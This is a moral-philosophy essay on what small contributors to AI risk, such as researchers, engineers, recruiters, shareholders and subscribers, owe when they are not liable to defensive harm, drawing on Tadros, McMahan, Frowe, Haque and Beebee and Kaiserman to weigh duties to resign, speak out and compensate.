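# What Small Contributors to AI Risk Owe When They Are Not Liable to Defensive Harm

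## Who counts as a small contributor, and what not being a legitimate target leaves open

Small contributors to AI risk are people whose work, money or purchases add slightly to a danger that a great many people create together. Some of them think the AI systems they help to build could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and they carry on helping. Moral philosophers have a detailed theory of when one person may harm another to stop a threat, and many of them conclude that nobody may attack people whose part in the threat is very small. That conclusion covers what others may do to the contributors, but it leaves open whether the contributors themselves ought to resign, turn down certain tasks, speak up, or pay something towards the risk they help to create.

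Small contributors are a mixed group. A pretraining researcher works on the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes Jacob Coxon, who spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before he resigned in September 2026. A data-centre engineer keeps the machines powered and cool. A recruiter fills research posts, perhaps without understanding much of the research. A small shareholder owns a small part of a company that develops AI or supplies the chips, and there may soon be many more of these shareholders, since both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A subscriber pays a monthly fee to use a chatbot.

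These people are small contributors because each adds little to the project, whatever their pay or rank. None of them could bring it about alone, and if any one of them left, it would usually go on much the same. The boundary of the group is blurred. A researcher whose idea makes a generation of models possible contributes more than a little, and a chief executive who decides whether to train the next model is not a small contributor by any definition.

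People inside the companies do take the danger seriously. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon's warning. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). This was his own estimate, not the company's, and he added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

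### The assumption of wrongful risk

Whether such people owe anything special depends on the assumption that the AI project as a whole wrongly exposes others to a serious risk of catastrophe. Many people reject this assumption, for different reasons.

Some think the risk too small or too speculative to matter. Others accept that it is real and defend the companies taking it. By Coxon's account, the thinking at Anthropic is that no rival will act as responsibly, so the company has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, cited fear of "less responsible" competitors and commercial pressure as reasons why companies keep building. If a company lowers the overall danger by taking part, its staff may wrong nobody. But every competitor can offer this defence, and it cannot be true of them all. The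 race could also be wrongful even if each company has a decent reason to join.

Ordinary driving raises a more philosophical doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) sets out Jonathan Quong's argument that the benefits of letting people drive prudently justify the practice despite its risks, so nobody has a right that others stay off the road. If building AI is like prudent driving, a researcher's work threatens no one's rights. But much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it is like driving, where pedestrians mostly gain from the practice and no single crash kills everyone.

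What contributors owe therefore depends on whether the project wrongly imposes a serious risk. Someone who denies that it does has a reason to deny most of the duties too.

### Liability, necessity and proportionality

If the assumption is true, may people whom the project endangers use force against those who contribute to it? The usual approach starts from everyone's right not to be killed or injured, and a permission to use defensive force needs an explanation that is consistent with that right.

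One explanation is liability. A person is liable to defensive harm when, through her own conduct, she has lost the right not to be harmed, up to a certain degree, to avert a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a jealous attacker whose victim can save his life only by throwing a grenade. If the victim throws it, the attacker has no complaint, no claim to compensation and no permission to fight back.

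A lesser-evil justification overrides a person's right without implying that he has lost it. For example, an engineer diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills a workman who has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed. If the engineer acts permissibly, it is because saving the five is important enough to override that right. Since the workman keeps his right, the good at stake must greatly exceed the harm, and most people think that those harmed on such grounds can claim compensation. So a company that defended its gamble with other people's lives as the lesser evil could still owe them compensation.

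Liability also differs from desert. A person deserves harm when it is fitting that he suffer for a wrong he did, even if his suffering prevents nothing. Liability depends on a threat that someone could still avert, and on many accounts it requires no blame. In *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004), Jeff McMahan grounds liability in moral responsibility for an unjust threat. He counts even a careful driver as responsible if her car endangers someone through no fault of hers, so she may be liable to some harm without deserving any. Other writers require blame, which makes fewer people liable.

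Two further limits protect even those who are liable. Proportionality rules out defensive harm whose bad effects are excessive relative to the good it achieves. For example, someone who faces a slap over spilled tomato juice may not use a flamethrower to prevent it. McMahan influentially distinguishes narrow proportionality, which limits the harm defenders may do to a liable person, from wide proportionality, which limits the harm they may do to people who are not liable and is far stricter. Necessity requires defenders to use the least harmful available means that will do, with harm to a liable person counting for less than harm to an innocent one. If breaking an attacker's arm would stop him just as surely as killing him, killing him is wrong even if it would be proportionate. The chance of success also matters, so killing can be necessary when it gives the victim a 90% chance of survival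 and breaking the attacker's arm gives only 10%.

### Why many philosophers rule out attacking small contributors

Most of the argument about small contributions comes from the ethics of war, where the small contributors are civilians who vote, pay taxes or make equipment for an unjust war. AI is similar in that a very large number of people contribute to a grave threat, but the parallel is inexact because armies mean to kill people and AI companies do not.

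McMahan considers an army medic who treats a soldier on the unjust side and so enables him to fight again. He argues that the medic's causal contribution, like that of providing soldiers with food, is "too remote" to count as an act of war. But a medic who intends to send the soldier back into battle may still be responsible to some extent for what the soldier then does, and liable accordingly. McMahan also argues that liability varies with responsibility, and that most civilians bear so little responsibility that a military attack on them would be wholly disproportionate. Each civilian also contributes so little to the threat, he argues, that attacking them would barely reduce it.

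Beebee and Kaiserman (2020) point out in *Causal Contribution in War* that writers often conflate these two reasons. Killing a minor contributor could end a threat by luck, for instance by frightening her leaders into a retreat, but those who think her contribution insignificant would still call the killing wrong.

Cécile Fabre states the causal version most precisely. She holds that merely participating in a wrongful venture does not make someone liable to direct attack; the contribution must, taken by itself, "meet a threshold of causal significance". Tightening screws on tank engines does not meet her threshold, but driving a truckload of munitions to an armoured division might. Beebee and Kaiserman reply that, on their own measure of causal share, a person's job reveals very little about how much they contribute. A screw that only one specialist could have tightened may matter more than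 a truck that anyone could have driven. Likewise, in AI, a data-centre engineer who solves a problem nobody else could may contribute more than a researcher on a team whose members are interchangeable.

Seth Lazar also thinks that very few noncombatants are causally responsible enough to be liable, but he doubts that theories like McMahan's can support that conclusion. In *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010), he observes that everyone in a modern state contributes at least slightly to what its government can do. If slight responsibility for a threat is enough for liability to lethal attack, few people besides children are exempt. If liability requires much more responsibility, civilians are exempt, but so are many soldiers, and it becomes hard to see how anyone could fight even a just war. In Frowe's restatement, the two groups overlap wherever one sets the threshold. An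 AI company presents a similar problem. If the threshold is low enough to make an ordinary pretraining researcher liable, subscribers may be liable too, and raising it enough to exempt them may also exempt most of the research staff.

Beebee and Kaiserman report that Helen Frowe, in *Defensive Killing* (2014), accepts a conclusion most writers want to avoid, that many civilians on the unjust side of a war have lost their right not to be killed. In her view, their immunity is practical, because attackers cannot identify them or cannot reach them without seriously harming innocent people.

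A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the appeal of her position. A man wants to drown someone in a bathtub and offers $20 to anyone who will help. While he holds the victim down, 110 helpers each pour in one litre of water, and 100 litres are enough to kill. Each helper supplies less than a hundredth of the water, and because ten litres are surplus, no single helper makes any difference to whether the victim dies. Yet it seems plausible that the victim is permitted to kill at least one helper if there is no other way to escape. If so, playing a small part does not always protect someone from defensive harm.

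This ought to trouble those at AI companies who take comfort from the number of their colleagues, but it does not show that anyone may attack them. In the example, the helpers know that the man in charge means to kill, and by stipulation, killing one of them frees the victim. By contrast, nobody could stop the development of AI by harming a recruiter or an engineer, because other people would do the work. Harm that averts nothing cannot be necessary, and on the account of liability that the encyclopedia attributes to Frowe, a person is liable only to harm that is a means of averting the threat. So her premises also do not justify attacks on small contributors to AI risk.

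What we can infer about small contributors' duties depends on why they are not legitimate targets. If the reason is that their part is small, one might expect their duties to be small as well. But the reason may instead be that attacking them would be useless, in which case we can't infer how serious their contribution was.

### What protection from attack leaves open

A person can still owe something even if nobody is permitted to attack her. A driver who carelessly backs into her neighbour's garden wall owes him the cost of repairs, even though he may not break her arm over it.

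Someone who is not liable to be killed can still be liable to a milder harm, because people are only ever liable to a certain amount of harm. McMahan says that voters and taxpayers in a country that fights an unjust war might be liable to the effects of certain economic sanctions, though they are not appropriate targets for military force. For someone who works at an AI company or owns shares in one, the equivalent might be losing income because of a boycott.

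The rest of the gap is between what others may do to a person and what she must do herself. People have a duty to pay their taxes, and that duty does not seem to depend on any earlier loss of rights. (Victor Tadros goes further and derives liability to harm from duties to bear it.) Some duties are enforceable, meaning that someone with the standing to do so may make a person perform them, as a court may make the driver pay for the wall. Other duties are not enforceable. A man who has promised to visit a friend in hospital ought to go, but no one may force him to. A contributor might have duties of either sort, so she could have a duty to leave her job even if no one were entitled to force her out.

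The contributors discussed here know of the risk and are free to leave. McMahan holds that blameless ignorance and duress reduce a person's responsibility, so both conditions affect how much one can ask of them. A recruiter who has never heard the warnings has an excuse, and an engineer whose right to remain in the country depends on the job may have one too. A well-paid researcher who has read Hubinger's post and could find other work next month has neither excuse.

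Some of the duties such a researcher might owe are forward-looking, meaning that they concern what she does from now on. The most drastic is to resign, as the shareholder might have to sell the shares and the subscriber might have to cancel the subscription. She might instead be free to stay if she refuses certain work, for example by declining capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, and accepting safety work, which is meant to make them less dangerous. She might also have to raise concerns with her managers, and with regulators or the public if the managers do nothing.

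Remedial duties arise because she has already contributed to a wrong or a wrongful risk, and they require her to undo it, counteract it or make up for it. Offsetting means doing good intended to cancel the expected harm of her contribution while she continues to contribute. For example, she might keep her job and give part of her salary to safety research. Compensation goes to the people who bear the risk. Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so any compensation for that danger would have to come beforehand and be for the risk itself.

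A single act can fulfill duties of both types. Anyone who discovers a dangerous flaw in a model should probably warn people about it, and a researcher who helped build the model may have a further reason to do so because of her contribution. An outsider has no remedial duty because he contributed nothing that he needs to make up for. If any of these duties grow with the size of a person's contribution, the remedial ones are the most likely to.

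## The view that a contributor's duties and liability are one scale

Victor Tadros, a legal philosopher, thinks that a person's duties often determine what others may do to her. He argues in *Duty and Liability* (2012) that if someone has an enforceable duty to bear a cost, others may impose that cost on her without wronging her, and so she is liable to it. If he is right, a fine, a lost salary and a broken arm all belong on one scale, and a small contributor could be liable to costs well above the lowest on that scale even though nobody may attack her.

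### From enforceable duty to liability

On Tadros's definition, a person is liable to a harm if knowingly imposing it on her to avert a threat, without her consent, does not wrong her. In *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, a conference draft of a paper that he published in 2016, he then argues in four steps:

1. If a person has an enforceable duty to do something that will harm her, and someone else has the standing to enforce it, then under some conditions he does not wrong her by forcing her to do it.
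2. So she is liable to that use of force, even though it will harm her.
3. By forcing her he harms her, but he does not wrong her.
4. So she is liable to that amount of harm at his hands.

For example, a careless driver who hits her neighbour's wall owes him for the damage. Paying leaves her worse off, but the court official who collects the money does not wrong her.

The argument depends almost entirely on the first step. In its favour, it seems incoherent to say that a person must bear a cost, that others may make her bear it, and that she still has a right that they don't. Tadros also offers a version of the familiar drowning child case, in which the only man who can rescue the child will lose a finger doing so. Tadros stipulates that the man must accept the loss of a finger, though he would not have to accept the loss of a foot. If he refuses, and someone else can save the child only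 by throwing the man into the water, Tadros thinks she may do so. Tadros assumes, without argument, that libertarians are wrong to deny that anyone may enforce a duty to rescue.

Most writers explain liability by saying that an attacker has forfeited his right not to be harmed. Tadros accepts this as a description but thinks it explains nothing, because saying that someone has forfeited this right is just another way of saying that harming him does not wrong him. Duties are more familiar, and it is easier to explain how people come to have them.

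An enforceable duty to bear some harm is enough to make a person liable to it, though Tadros leaves open whether people can become liable in other ways. So if a person is not liable to some harm, nobody may enforce a duty on her to bear it. If nobody may kill small contributors to stop the AI project, then nobody may make them give up their lives for that purpose either. This does not settle whether anyone may make them give up their salaries.

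The purpose of a payment matters too. Tadros points out that a high earner may be liable to pay half of her top income in tax and yet not be liable to pay it towards an unjust war. Likewise, a researcher who owes part of her salary towards reducing the danger from AI does not owe it to anyone who could put the money to good use.

### Causing a threat and trying to cause one

Everyone owes something to a stranger in mortal danger, so an account of what contributors owe has to explain what they owe beyond that. Tadros approaches this through a case he calls Unread Letter. Veronica and Wilma both want Dan dead, and each independently posts a letter to Kev, a hit man, telling him to shoot Dan at noon. Wilma's letter gets lost. Kev receives Veronica's letter, acts on it and finds Dan while Veronica, Wilma and an innocent bystander, Irene, are standing nearby. If Wilma's letter had arrived instead,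 Kev would have done the same.

Suppose that only Irene can stop Kev, and that she will suffer a small injury if she does. She had no part in the plot, but she has a duty to rescue Dan even though she will be injured. Tadros thinks that Dan may force her to do it if he has tried and failed to persuade her, so even a bystander is liable to some harm.

Suppose Dan can force either Wilma or Irene to help, and either would suffer the same injury. Tossing a coin would be strange. Wilma tried to have him killed and failed only because of the post, so she owes him a response, and an apology seems too little. Tadros concludes that culpability raises what a person must bear even if she has caused nothing. He does not think this is because Wilma deserves to suffer. If desert were the reason, Dan could just as well pick another failed murderer who had never heard of him, and it would be better to pick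 a worse one.

Veronica and Wilma are equally culpable, but Tadros thinks that if Dan can choose between them, he should choose Veronica, because her letter prompted Kev to attack him. If she stands by while Kev shoots, she will have killed Dan, whereas Wilma will only have let him die, and Tadros holds that the reasons against killing are much stronger than those against letting die. Some people will object that only luck separates the two women. The same disagreement could arise over two researchers who work equally hard to make models more powerful, if one devises a method that goes into the next model and the other's ideas never work. Tadros would presumably expect more of the researcher whose method worked, while someone who thinks luck is irrelevant would expect the same of both.

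Choices like Dan's show who should come first more clearly than they show how much anyone must bear. Veronica's part in causing the threat might only break a tie. Another case from Tadros bears more directly on how much someone must bear. A tornado blows a man down a well, and his falling body will kill someone at the bottom unless somebody diverts it. Tadros suggests that a bystander might have to divert it if he would lose a finger by doing so, but not if he would lose a leg. The falling man is no more to blame than the bystander, yet Tadros thinks he clearly could not refuse to give up a leg. Tadros argues that a person gets most of the benefit of his own body and so must also bear more of the burden when it endangers others. If that is right, causing a threat can greatly increase how much a person must bear, even if he is not at fault.

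A pretraining researcher differs from the falling man because any harm from her work comes about through many other people's decisions. Tadros thinks such distance affects what a person owes. He imagines a driver who reverses out of his drive and kills a baby whose father has left it under the wheel. The driver could not have known the baby was there, but he owes the mother an apology even if it means missing an important job interview. His wife, who had asked him to go out for eggs, owes less. The television chef whose recipe called for the eggs owes next to nothing. Tadros admits he has no theory of where remoteness begins.

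He also says that if the chef had known what would happen, she would have had a decisive reason to choose another recipe. Many contributors to AI risk do know of the danger. Remoteness may therefore reduce what a recruiter must do to make up for her past work but do little to excuse her if she keeps recruiting.

### Salaries, and the limit at bodily harm

Tadros's closest case to the position of AI staff involves a bogus charity. A man gives money to the charity for twenty years, with no reason to suspect anything, and then discovers that it is a front for criminals who are planning to kill people. Tadros thinks he still has a stronger duty to prevent the killings than someone who never gave, though he need not sacrifice his life. If he had instead done paid work for the charity, his duty might be even stronger, because he would have benefited as well as contributed. Tadros notes that many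 people reason the same way about countries that grew rich while adding to global warming before anyone knew of the danger.

AI staff resemble the paid worker, but those who have read the warnings lack his excuse of ignorance. A shareholder whose shares have risen has also benefited. A subscriber has benefited a little, to the extent that the chatbot's help is worth more to her than what she pays for it.

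If a small contributor has an enforceable duty to give up a salary, then on Tadros's view she is liable to lose it. It would then be misleading to say that small contributors are not liable, without specifying that they are not liable to serious bodily harm. Much of the literature obscures this because nearly all its examples involve killing. Tadros says that writers who set out to discuss liability to harm get distracted by liability to death, and that the better test is whether a contributor must bear any more than a bystander.

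Even the limit at bodily harm depends on what a person's sacrifice would achieve, and not only on the size of her contribution. Tadros believes that a bystander would have a duty to give up his life if nothing else would save the rest of the human race. No small contributor to AI risk is in that position, because her death would save nobody.

### What leaving would cost an engineer

Suppose an engineer at an AI company earns $400,000 a year and could earn $250,000 elsewhere. The company has also promised her shares worth $600,000, half if she is still there in one year and half if she is still there in two. If she leaves today instead of in two years, she gives up $300,000 in pay and $600,000 in shares. Suppose also that someone in her position must bear a loss of up to $500,000 to stop contributing. Leaving now would cost her $900,000, so she may stay. A year later she has half of the shares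 and leaving would cost her only $450,000, so she must go.

It is odd that her duty to leave should depend on the vesting schedule, and odder still that the company could keep putting off the duty by promising her more shares. One answer is that future rewards from a wrongful project should not count as a cost, just as the charity's employee could hardly complain about losing his next bonus from the criminals. If we leave out the shares, resigning costs the engineer $300,000 and she must leave today. One could also reply that the limit should rise with what she has gained from the project, which fits Tadros's view that benefiting strengthens the duty. Either way, we have to decide which losses count before we can apply a rule about costs.

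### Haque's cap and Frowe's reply

The example assumes some limit to what a contributor must bear. Adil Haque, a Rutgers Law School professor who writes on the law and ethics of war, proposes a way to set that limit. He argues that a person's liability for contributing to an unjust threat never exceeds the burden she was initially required to bear to avoid contributing. He adds that civilians are not required to accept death to avoid contributing indirectly to an unjust war. Together these claims imply that civilians who contribute indirectly are not liable to lethal attack.

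The cap is the most she would have been morally required to give up to avoid contributing, which may be more than refusing would have cost her. Suppose the engineer would have been required to turn down her job at a cost of up to $500,000, but turning it down would have cost her only $200,000. Her cap is $500,000. Even if a levy of $700,000 on people like her would do more to reduce the danger, she could be charged only $500,000 for contributing, though she would still owe whatever taxes everyone else owes.

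The cap has some appeal, since it seems unfair to tell an engineer that she may contribute to a project if refusing would cost her more than $500,000, and then to take more than that from her because she contributed. But the cap is harder to apply to a job than to a single act. She decides each year whether to stay, and if each year's work is a separate contribution with its own cap, her total liability could grow well past $500,000.

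Tadros raises, but does not pursue, a possibility that counts against the cap. If the man at the pond refuses to lose a finger to save the child, it may become permissible to inflict a greater harm on him, since he could have avoided that harm by doing his duty. An engineer who ignored a clear duty to leave three years ago might likewise be liable to lose more now than she would have lost by leaving then.

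Helen Frowe, who accepts that many civilians have lost their right against lethal attack, has argued that Haque's defence of each claim fails. Without the cap, a contributor could be liable to lose more than she had to give up to stay out of the project. If the claim about lethal costs fails, the cap might stand but be much higher, and it would no longer explain why indirect contributors are safe from attack. The safety of AI staff would then have to rest on other grounds, mainly that harming them would avert nothing.

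### Who may enforce these duties

Someone may have an enforceable duty without everyone being permitted to enforce it. Dan may force Irene to help him because he is about to die and has no court to turn to. Nobody is in that position in relation to a recruiter at an AI company.

The strongest reason for leaving enforcement to the law is that the law can be effective. A stranger who forced one engineer out of her job would avert no more harm than if he had attacked her, so he could not claim that her loss was necessary. But a government can ban a type of training at every company it governs, or tax the pay and share gains of everyone in the industry and spend the money on safety work. Each person's loss is then part of a measure that might reduce the risk.

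A government is also better able to settle the disputed questions. People disagree about whether the AI project is wrongful, and they would disagree about the figures in the engineer's case. A private enforcer would act on his own answers to both questions. He would also probably choose his targets badly. Tadros holds that imposing a burden on a person wrongs her when someone much more liable could bear it instead, and someone acting alone is likely to reach the recruiter whose name is on a website before he reaches the chief executive.

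Tadros's views on conscription support the same conclusion. Tadros argues that a country that needs an army may force people to serve if it chooses them by a fair procedure and they are no worse off than they would have been without conscription. In his example, five people are running from a tiger that will kill them all if they stay together, but four can escape if one stops to fight it. They draw lots and Bertha loses. Tadros thinks she must then face the tiger, and that the others may throw her to it if she refuses. She is liable partly because the selection was fair, and a vigilante cannot provide a comparable procedure. Some philosophers go further and hold that duties to rescue are enforceable only among members of a state. If they are right, private people could never enforce a duty of this type.

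The condition that Dan must try persuasion before force also applies here. Critics and customers can pressure AI staff without special standing, because nobody has a right to their praise or money. The company has authority over its employees, but we can hardly rely on it to enforce duties against its own project.

Tadros's account also affects how lawmakers should count losses that a law imposes on AI staff as a side effect. He describes an engineer who has been well paid for years to build a remote-controlled plane. The plane's material interferes with the controls, which nobody could have foreseen, and the plane heads towards a stranger. Tadros thinks the stranger may deflect it even if it will then kill the engineer, though she may not pull him in front of her as a shield. His rough explanation is that when harm to contributors is a side effect, we may discount the part they had a duty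 to bear anyway. So if a ban on training larger models would cost each employee $900,000, and each had a duty to give up $500,000, only the remaining $400,000 would count fully against the ban.

### Speaking out

Some duties do not fit this scheme, most clearly the duty to speak out. A court can make a witness say what she knows, and a regulator can demand a company's test results. But a researcher's public warning is convincing partly because she chose to give it and risked something. If the law required every researcher to announce how likely she thought a catastrophe was, the announcements would be much less convincing. Many people would also say that freedom of speech includes the freedom to keep quiet, even for someone who ought to speak.

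Tadros allows for a duty without liability. He says that forcing a person to do her duty does not wrong her, assuming she has no right to do wrong. If a researcher has a right to stay silent even when silence is wrong, she can have a duty to speak without being liable to any penalty for failing to.

Tadros also considers a variation on the pond case in which the man is paralysed and others can save the child only by pushing him in. He thinks the man ought to authorise the push, but that others may go ahead if he refuses, because his agreement matters mainly as a way for him to do his duty freely. Others have no such option when a researcher stays silent, because they cannot give her honest warning for her.

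The argument ties liability only to duties that others may enforce, so the fact that nobody may punish a researcher for her silence is no evidence that she is permitted to stay silent. If speaking out would lose her $300,000 in unvested shares, she still has to ask whether that is too much to expect of her, much as she would if a court could order her to speak.

### Quong's doubt about damages

The example of the court and the careless driver assumes that paying damages and suffering defensive harm are the same sort of thing. According to Tadros, Jonathan Quong doubts this, because liability to pay damages may have a very different moral basis from liability to preventive harm. The two do differ in practice. An insurer can pay a driver's damages for her, and she can pay long after the accident, when it is too late to prevent it.

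Tadros replies that the duties are too closely related for their foundations to be so different. A person who has a duty not to injure someone also has a duty to stop an injury she has set in motion, and a duty to make up for it if she fails. He thinks it would be surprising if entirely different considerations determined when others may enforce each duty.

Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, takes a similar view but, unlike Tadros, bases liability on forfeiture. A badly injured walker breaks into an empty cabin to bandage her wounds and call for help. She acts permissibly, but she owes the owner for the window and the supplies. Someone on Quong's side could point out that the owner would not have been permitted to keep her out, so she is liable to pay without being liable to prevention. Bazargan attributes this difference to how much each would harm her, since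 she would die if she were kept out but not if she had to repay the owner. This seems a good answer, but it shows only that one apparent counterexample fails, not that damages and defensive harm always have the same basis.

This dispute matters less for small contributors than it may seem. If Tadros is right, their liability to pay is on the same scale as their liability to defensive harm, and their immunity from attack only sets an upper limit on their liability. If Quong is right, compensation is a separate matter, and immunity from attack has even less bearing on whether they owe it. Tadros could then no longer rely on the court example, but he could still use the pond and income tax examples, which don't involve damages.

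## The view that duties shrink with one's share of the threat

A limit on what contributors must bear does not settle whether each of them must bear that much. Two engineers who could each afford to lose $500,000 may have contributed very different amounts to the danger, and many people would expect less of the one who contributed less. On this view, a contributor owes in proportion to her causal share, which is the fraction of the causing of a threat that we assign to her. If 5,000 people contribute equally to AI development, each owes a five-thousandth of what they owe together.

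### Why the person who did more should pay more

The idea is most convincing when a cost has to be divided. Suppose slurry from three farms pollutes a river, and the clean-up costs $90,000. The first farm produced two-thirds of the slurry, and the other two produced a sixth each. It seems fair for the first farmer to pay $60,000 and the others $15,000 each. If every farmer owed the full cost, the villagers downstream could collect $270,000, three times what they need. If each owed a third, the two small polluters would be paying part of the large one's share. Proportional shares cover the cost exactly once, and no farmer pays for another's pollution.

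Several writers hold that people who contribute to a collective harm should cover its costs between them, at least if the harm would otherwise violate the victims' rights. Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, doubts that this principle holds as generally as they suppose. But where it does hold, it is natural to divide the costs by contribution.

Many people think the same about defensive harm. Beebee and Kaiserman imagine two aggressors, one who threatens to kill one innocent person and another who threatens to kill two. Killing either aggressor would frighten the other into surrendering. All else equal, the defenders should kill the one who threatens two. Similarly, if either a senior researcher or a recruiter had to lose a year's pay to make AI safer, most people would probably choose the researcher.

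Responsibility for a wrong is hard to divide among the people who commit it. If two men kill a walker by pushing a boulder onto him, neither is guilty of only half a killing, and neither becomes less guilty if a third man helps. So anyone who thinks duties shrink with one's share of the threat has to say which duties can be divided. The duty to compensate plausibly can, because the victims should be compensated only once, but it is much less clear that the duty to stop pushing can.

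### Measuring a causal share

The farmers' shares are easy to measure because each has his own slurry, but the threat from AI does not divide into parts that belong to particular contributors. Beebee and Kaiserman describe a cabinet whose members all vote to start an unjust war. No minister causes a portion of the war. Nor does any single vote make a difference, because the motion would have passed without it. Yet all the ministers contributed, and one may have contributed more than the rest if the others tend to follow her lead.

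Beebee and Kaiserman base their measure on a theory of what causes are. Several events together cause an effect if they are jointly enough for it in the circumstances and would not be enough if any one of them were missing. An event either is a cause or is not, but some causes contribute more than others, just as one co-author of a book may supply more of the ideas than another. Roughly, the cause that contributed most is the one that came closest to being enough by itself. A cause's degree of contribution is the probability of the effect given that cause and the background circumstances, divided by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all the causes.

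Their main example is a car crash caused by a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm. The driver is so drunk that almost any distraction, even a butterfly on the wing mirror, would have made him lose control. The rain is light and would not have troubled a sober driver. Suppose the probability of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain. The drunkenness then contributed 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82, and the rain 0.2/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.18. If instead the driver had been only slightly drunk, in a storm so violent that any lapse of attention would have caused a crash, his drunkenness would have contributed almost nothing.

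If an AI project has 5,000 contributors and the probability of a catastrophe given any one person's work is the same number, *p*, then each person's share is *p*/(5,000*p*), or 0.02%. Since *p* cancels out, the share is the same whether the catastrophe is nearly certain or very unlikely. The share only compares contributors with one another and does not measure how dangerous the project is.

A project of that size would probably go ahead if any one of its contributors dropped out. In that case the 5,000 do not count as a set of causes in the sense above, since the project does not need all of them. Beebee and Kaiserman allow for this by saying that several sets of events may each have caused the same threat, and that we can work out a person's share within each set. If any 4,999 contributors would be enough, there are 5,000 such sets. Each person belongs to all but one of them, with a share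 of one in 4,999 in each.

Many people would assume that a recruiter has a smaller share than a researcher because her work is further from the danger. The legal philosopher Michael Moore has argued that a cause weakens with the number of events between it and its effect. Beebee and Kaiserman object that this number depends on how finely one describes what happened, and they offer two cases in which distance is misleading. In the first, a man plants a bomb under someone's house and lights a slow fuse, and the bomb goes off days later. In the second, the fuse fizzles out within seconds, but lightning then happens to strike the bomb. The victim dies in both cases, but the man contributed more in the first, despite the delay, because once he had lit a working fuse the death was very likely.

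Moore later proposed multiplying shares along the chain. If the dryness of a match was 20% of the cause of its lighting, and the next three steps towards an explosion had shares of 40%, 40% and 50%, then the dryness was 1.6% of the cause of the explosion. To argue in the same way that her own share is tiny, a recruiter would need a figure for every step, and Moore admits that he cannot supply them.

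### Why a job title does not reveal a share

Beebee and Kaiserman reply to Cécile Fabre that no jobs reliably involve larger shares of a threat than others, because a person's share also depends on facts outside their own actions, such as whether someone else stood ready to do the same work. This makes Fabre's threshold of causal significance harder to apply.

Suppose a researcher discovers a training method that makes a dangerous model possible, and an engineer supplies the computing power. Because computing power is easy to find and the method is not, the probability of a dangerous model is 0.8 given the method but only 0.1 given the computing power. The researcher's share is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and the engineer's is about 0.11. If a rival team was about to publish the same method, the probability given the computing power rises to 0.8, and the researcher and engineer each have a share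 of one half. The researcher did the same work in both versions, but her share fell in the second because there was a back-up cause, a team she may never have heard of.

A proportional view makes duties depend partly on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if this person did not. It also makes those duties very hard to know. Beebee and Kaiserman concede that soldiers can rarely work out each person's share of a threat, and that crude lines between groups may be the best anyone can do in war. This uncertainty is in one respect more awkward for contributors to AI risk, because a researcher who does not know her share must still decide whether to go to work, while a soldier who is unsure whether someone is liable can hold his fire.

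Some philosophers doubt that people have shares of a threat at all. Carolina Sartorio argues that the idea is incoherent, because one can rank causes by how necessary they were or by how close they came to being sufficient, and the two rankings sometimes conflict. Beebee and Kaiserman reply that there may be two sorts of causal contribution, so there may be no answer to which of two people is more responsible. Their reply preserves the concept of shares but gives little help in dividing duties among contributors.

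Beebee and Kaiserman report that Tadros denies that contributing to a greater degree makes anyone liable to more harm. If he is right, he needs another explanation of why the television chef owes less than the driver who cooked from her recipe. Beebee and Kaiserman suspect that the intuitions he relies on, about whom we have most reason to kill, may reflect blame rather than liability. They want only to make the claim that degrees of contribution matter to liability precise enough for others to test, and do not endorse it themselves.

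### A small fraction of a very large number

Those who think that degrees of contribution matter need not believe in a threshold below which contributors are never liable. Beebee and Kaiserman point out that a sufficiently severe threat could make someone liable even if she contributed only a little. The same could be true of duties, since a small share of an enormous harm may still be very large.

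Dividing responsibility among many people can leave nobody with a reason to act. *Tortfest* (Dillbary 2013) gives an example with four bystanders, each of whom could spend $60 to prevent an expected loss of $100 to a victim. The precaution is worth taking, but if the four would split the damages equally, each expects to pay only $25, so none of them takes it. As the number of bystanders grows, the amount each expects to pay falls towards zero. If duties shrank in the same way, each member of a large enough group would owe almost nothing.

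With AI, however, the number of expected deaths to be divided among contributors is very large. If a project has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, that is 800 million expected deaths, and if 5,000 people contribute equally, each one's share is 160,000. These figures are not estimates, and contributions to a real project would surely be unequal. If the chance is only 0.1%, each share is still 1,600 expected deaths. The chance would have to fall to about one in 1.6 million for each share to be a single expected death.

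Even when contributions are very unequal, a small contributor's share can still amount to many expected deaths. Suppose that 50 leaders account for 99% of the causal contribution, and the other 4,950 people split the remaining 1% equally. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, each of the 4,950 still has a share of about 1,600 expected deaths, and at 0.1% about 16. Subscribers have much smaller shares because there are so many of them. If 800 million people contributed equally to a 10% chance, each would have a share of one expected death, and a typical subscriber surely contributes far less than an equal share.

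One engineer's resignation would not necessarily save 160,000 people. That figure is her share of the deaths expected from what all the contributors do together, and the difference she makes on her own may be close to nothing. But if duties depend on shares, a share that large is hard to reconcile with a small duty. If she would lose $900,000 by resigning, that is less than $6 for each expected death in a share of 160,000, and about $560 for each in a share of 1,600.

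At this scale, the size of the share also stops mattering much. A contributor with a share of 160,000 expected deaths cannot owe a hundred times as much as one with a share of 1,600, because neither has that much to give. If nobody must bear more than $500,000, both may well owe the full amount. Shares would then affect only the duties of people whose contributions are small enough to keep them below the limit. That group probably includes many subscribers but not the research staff.

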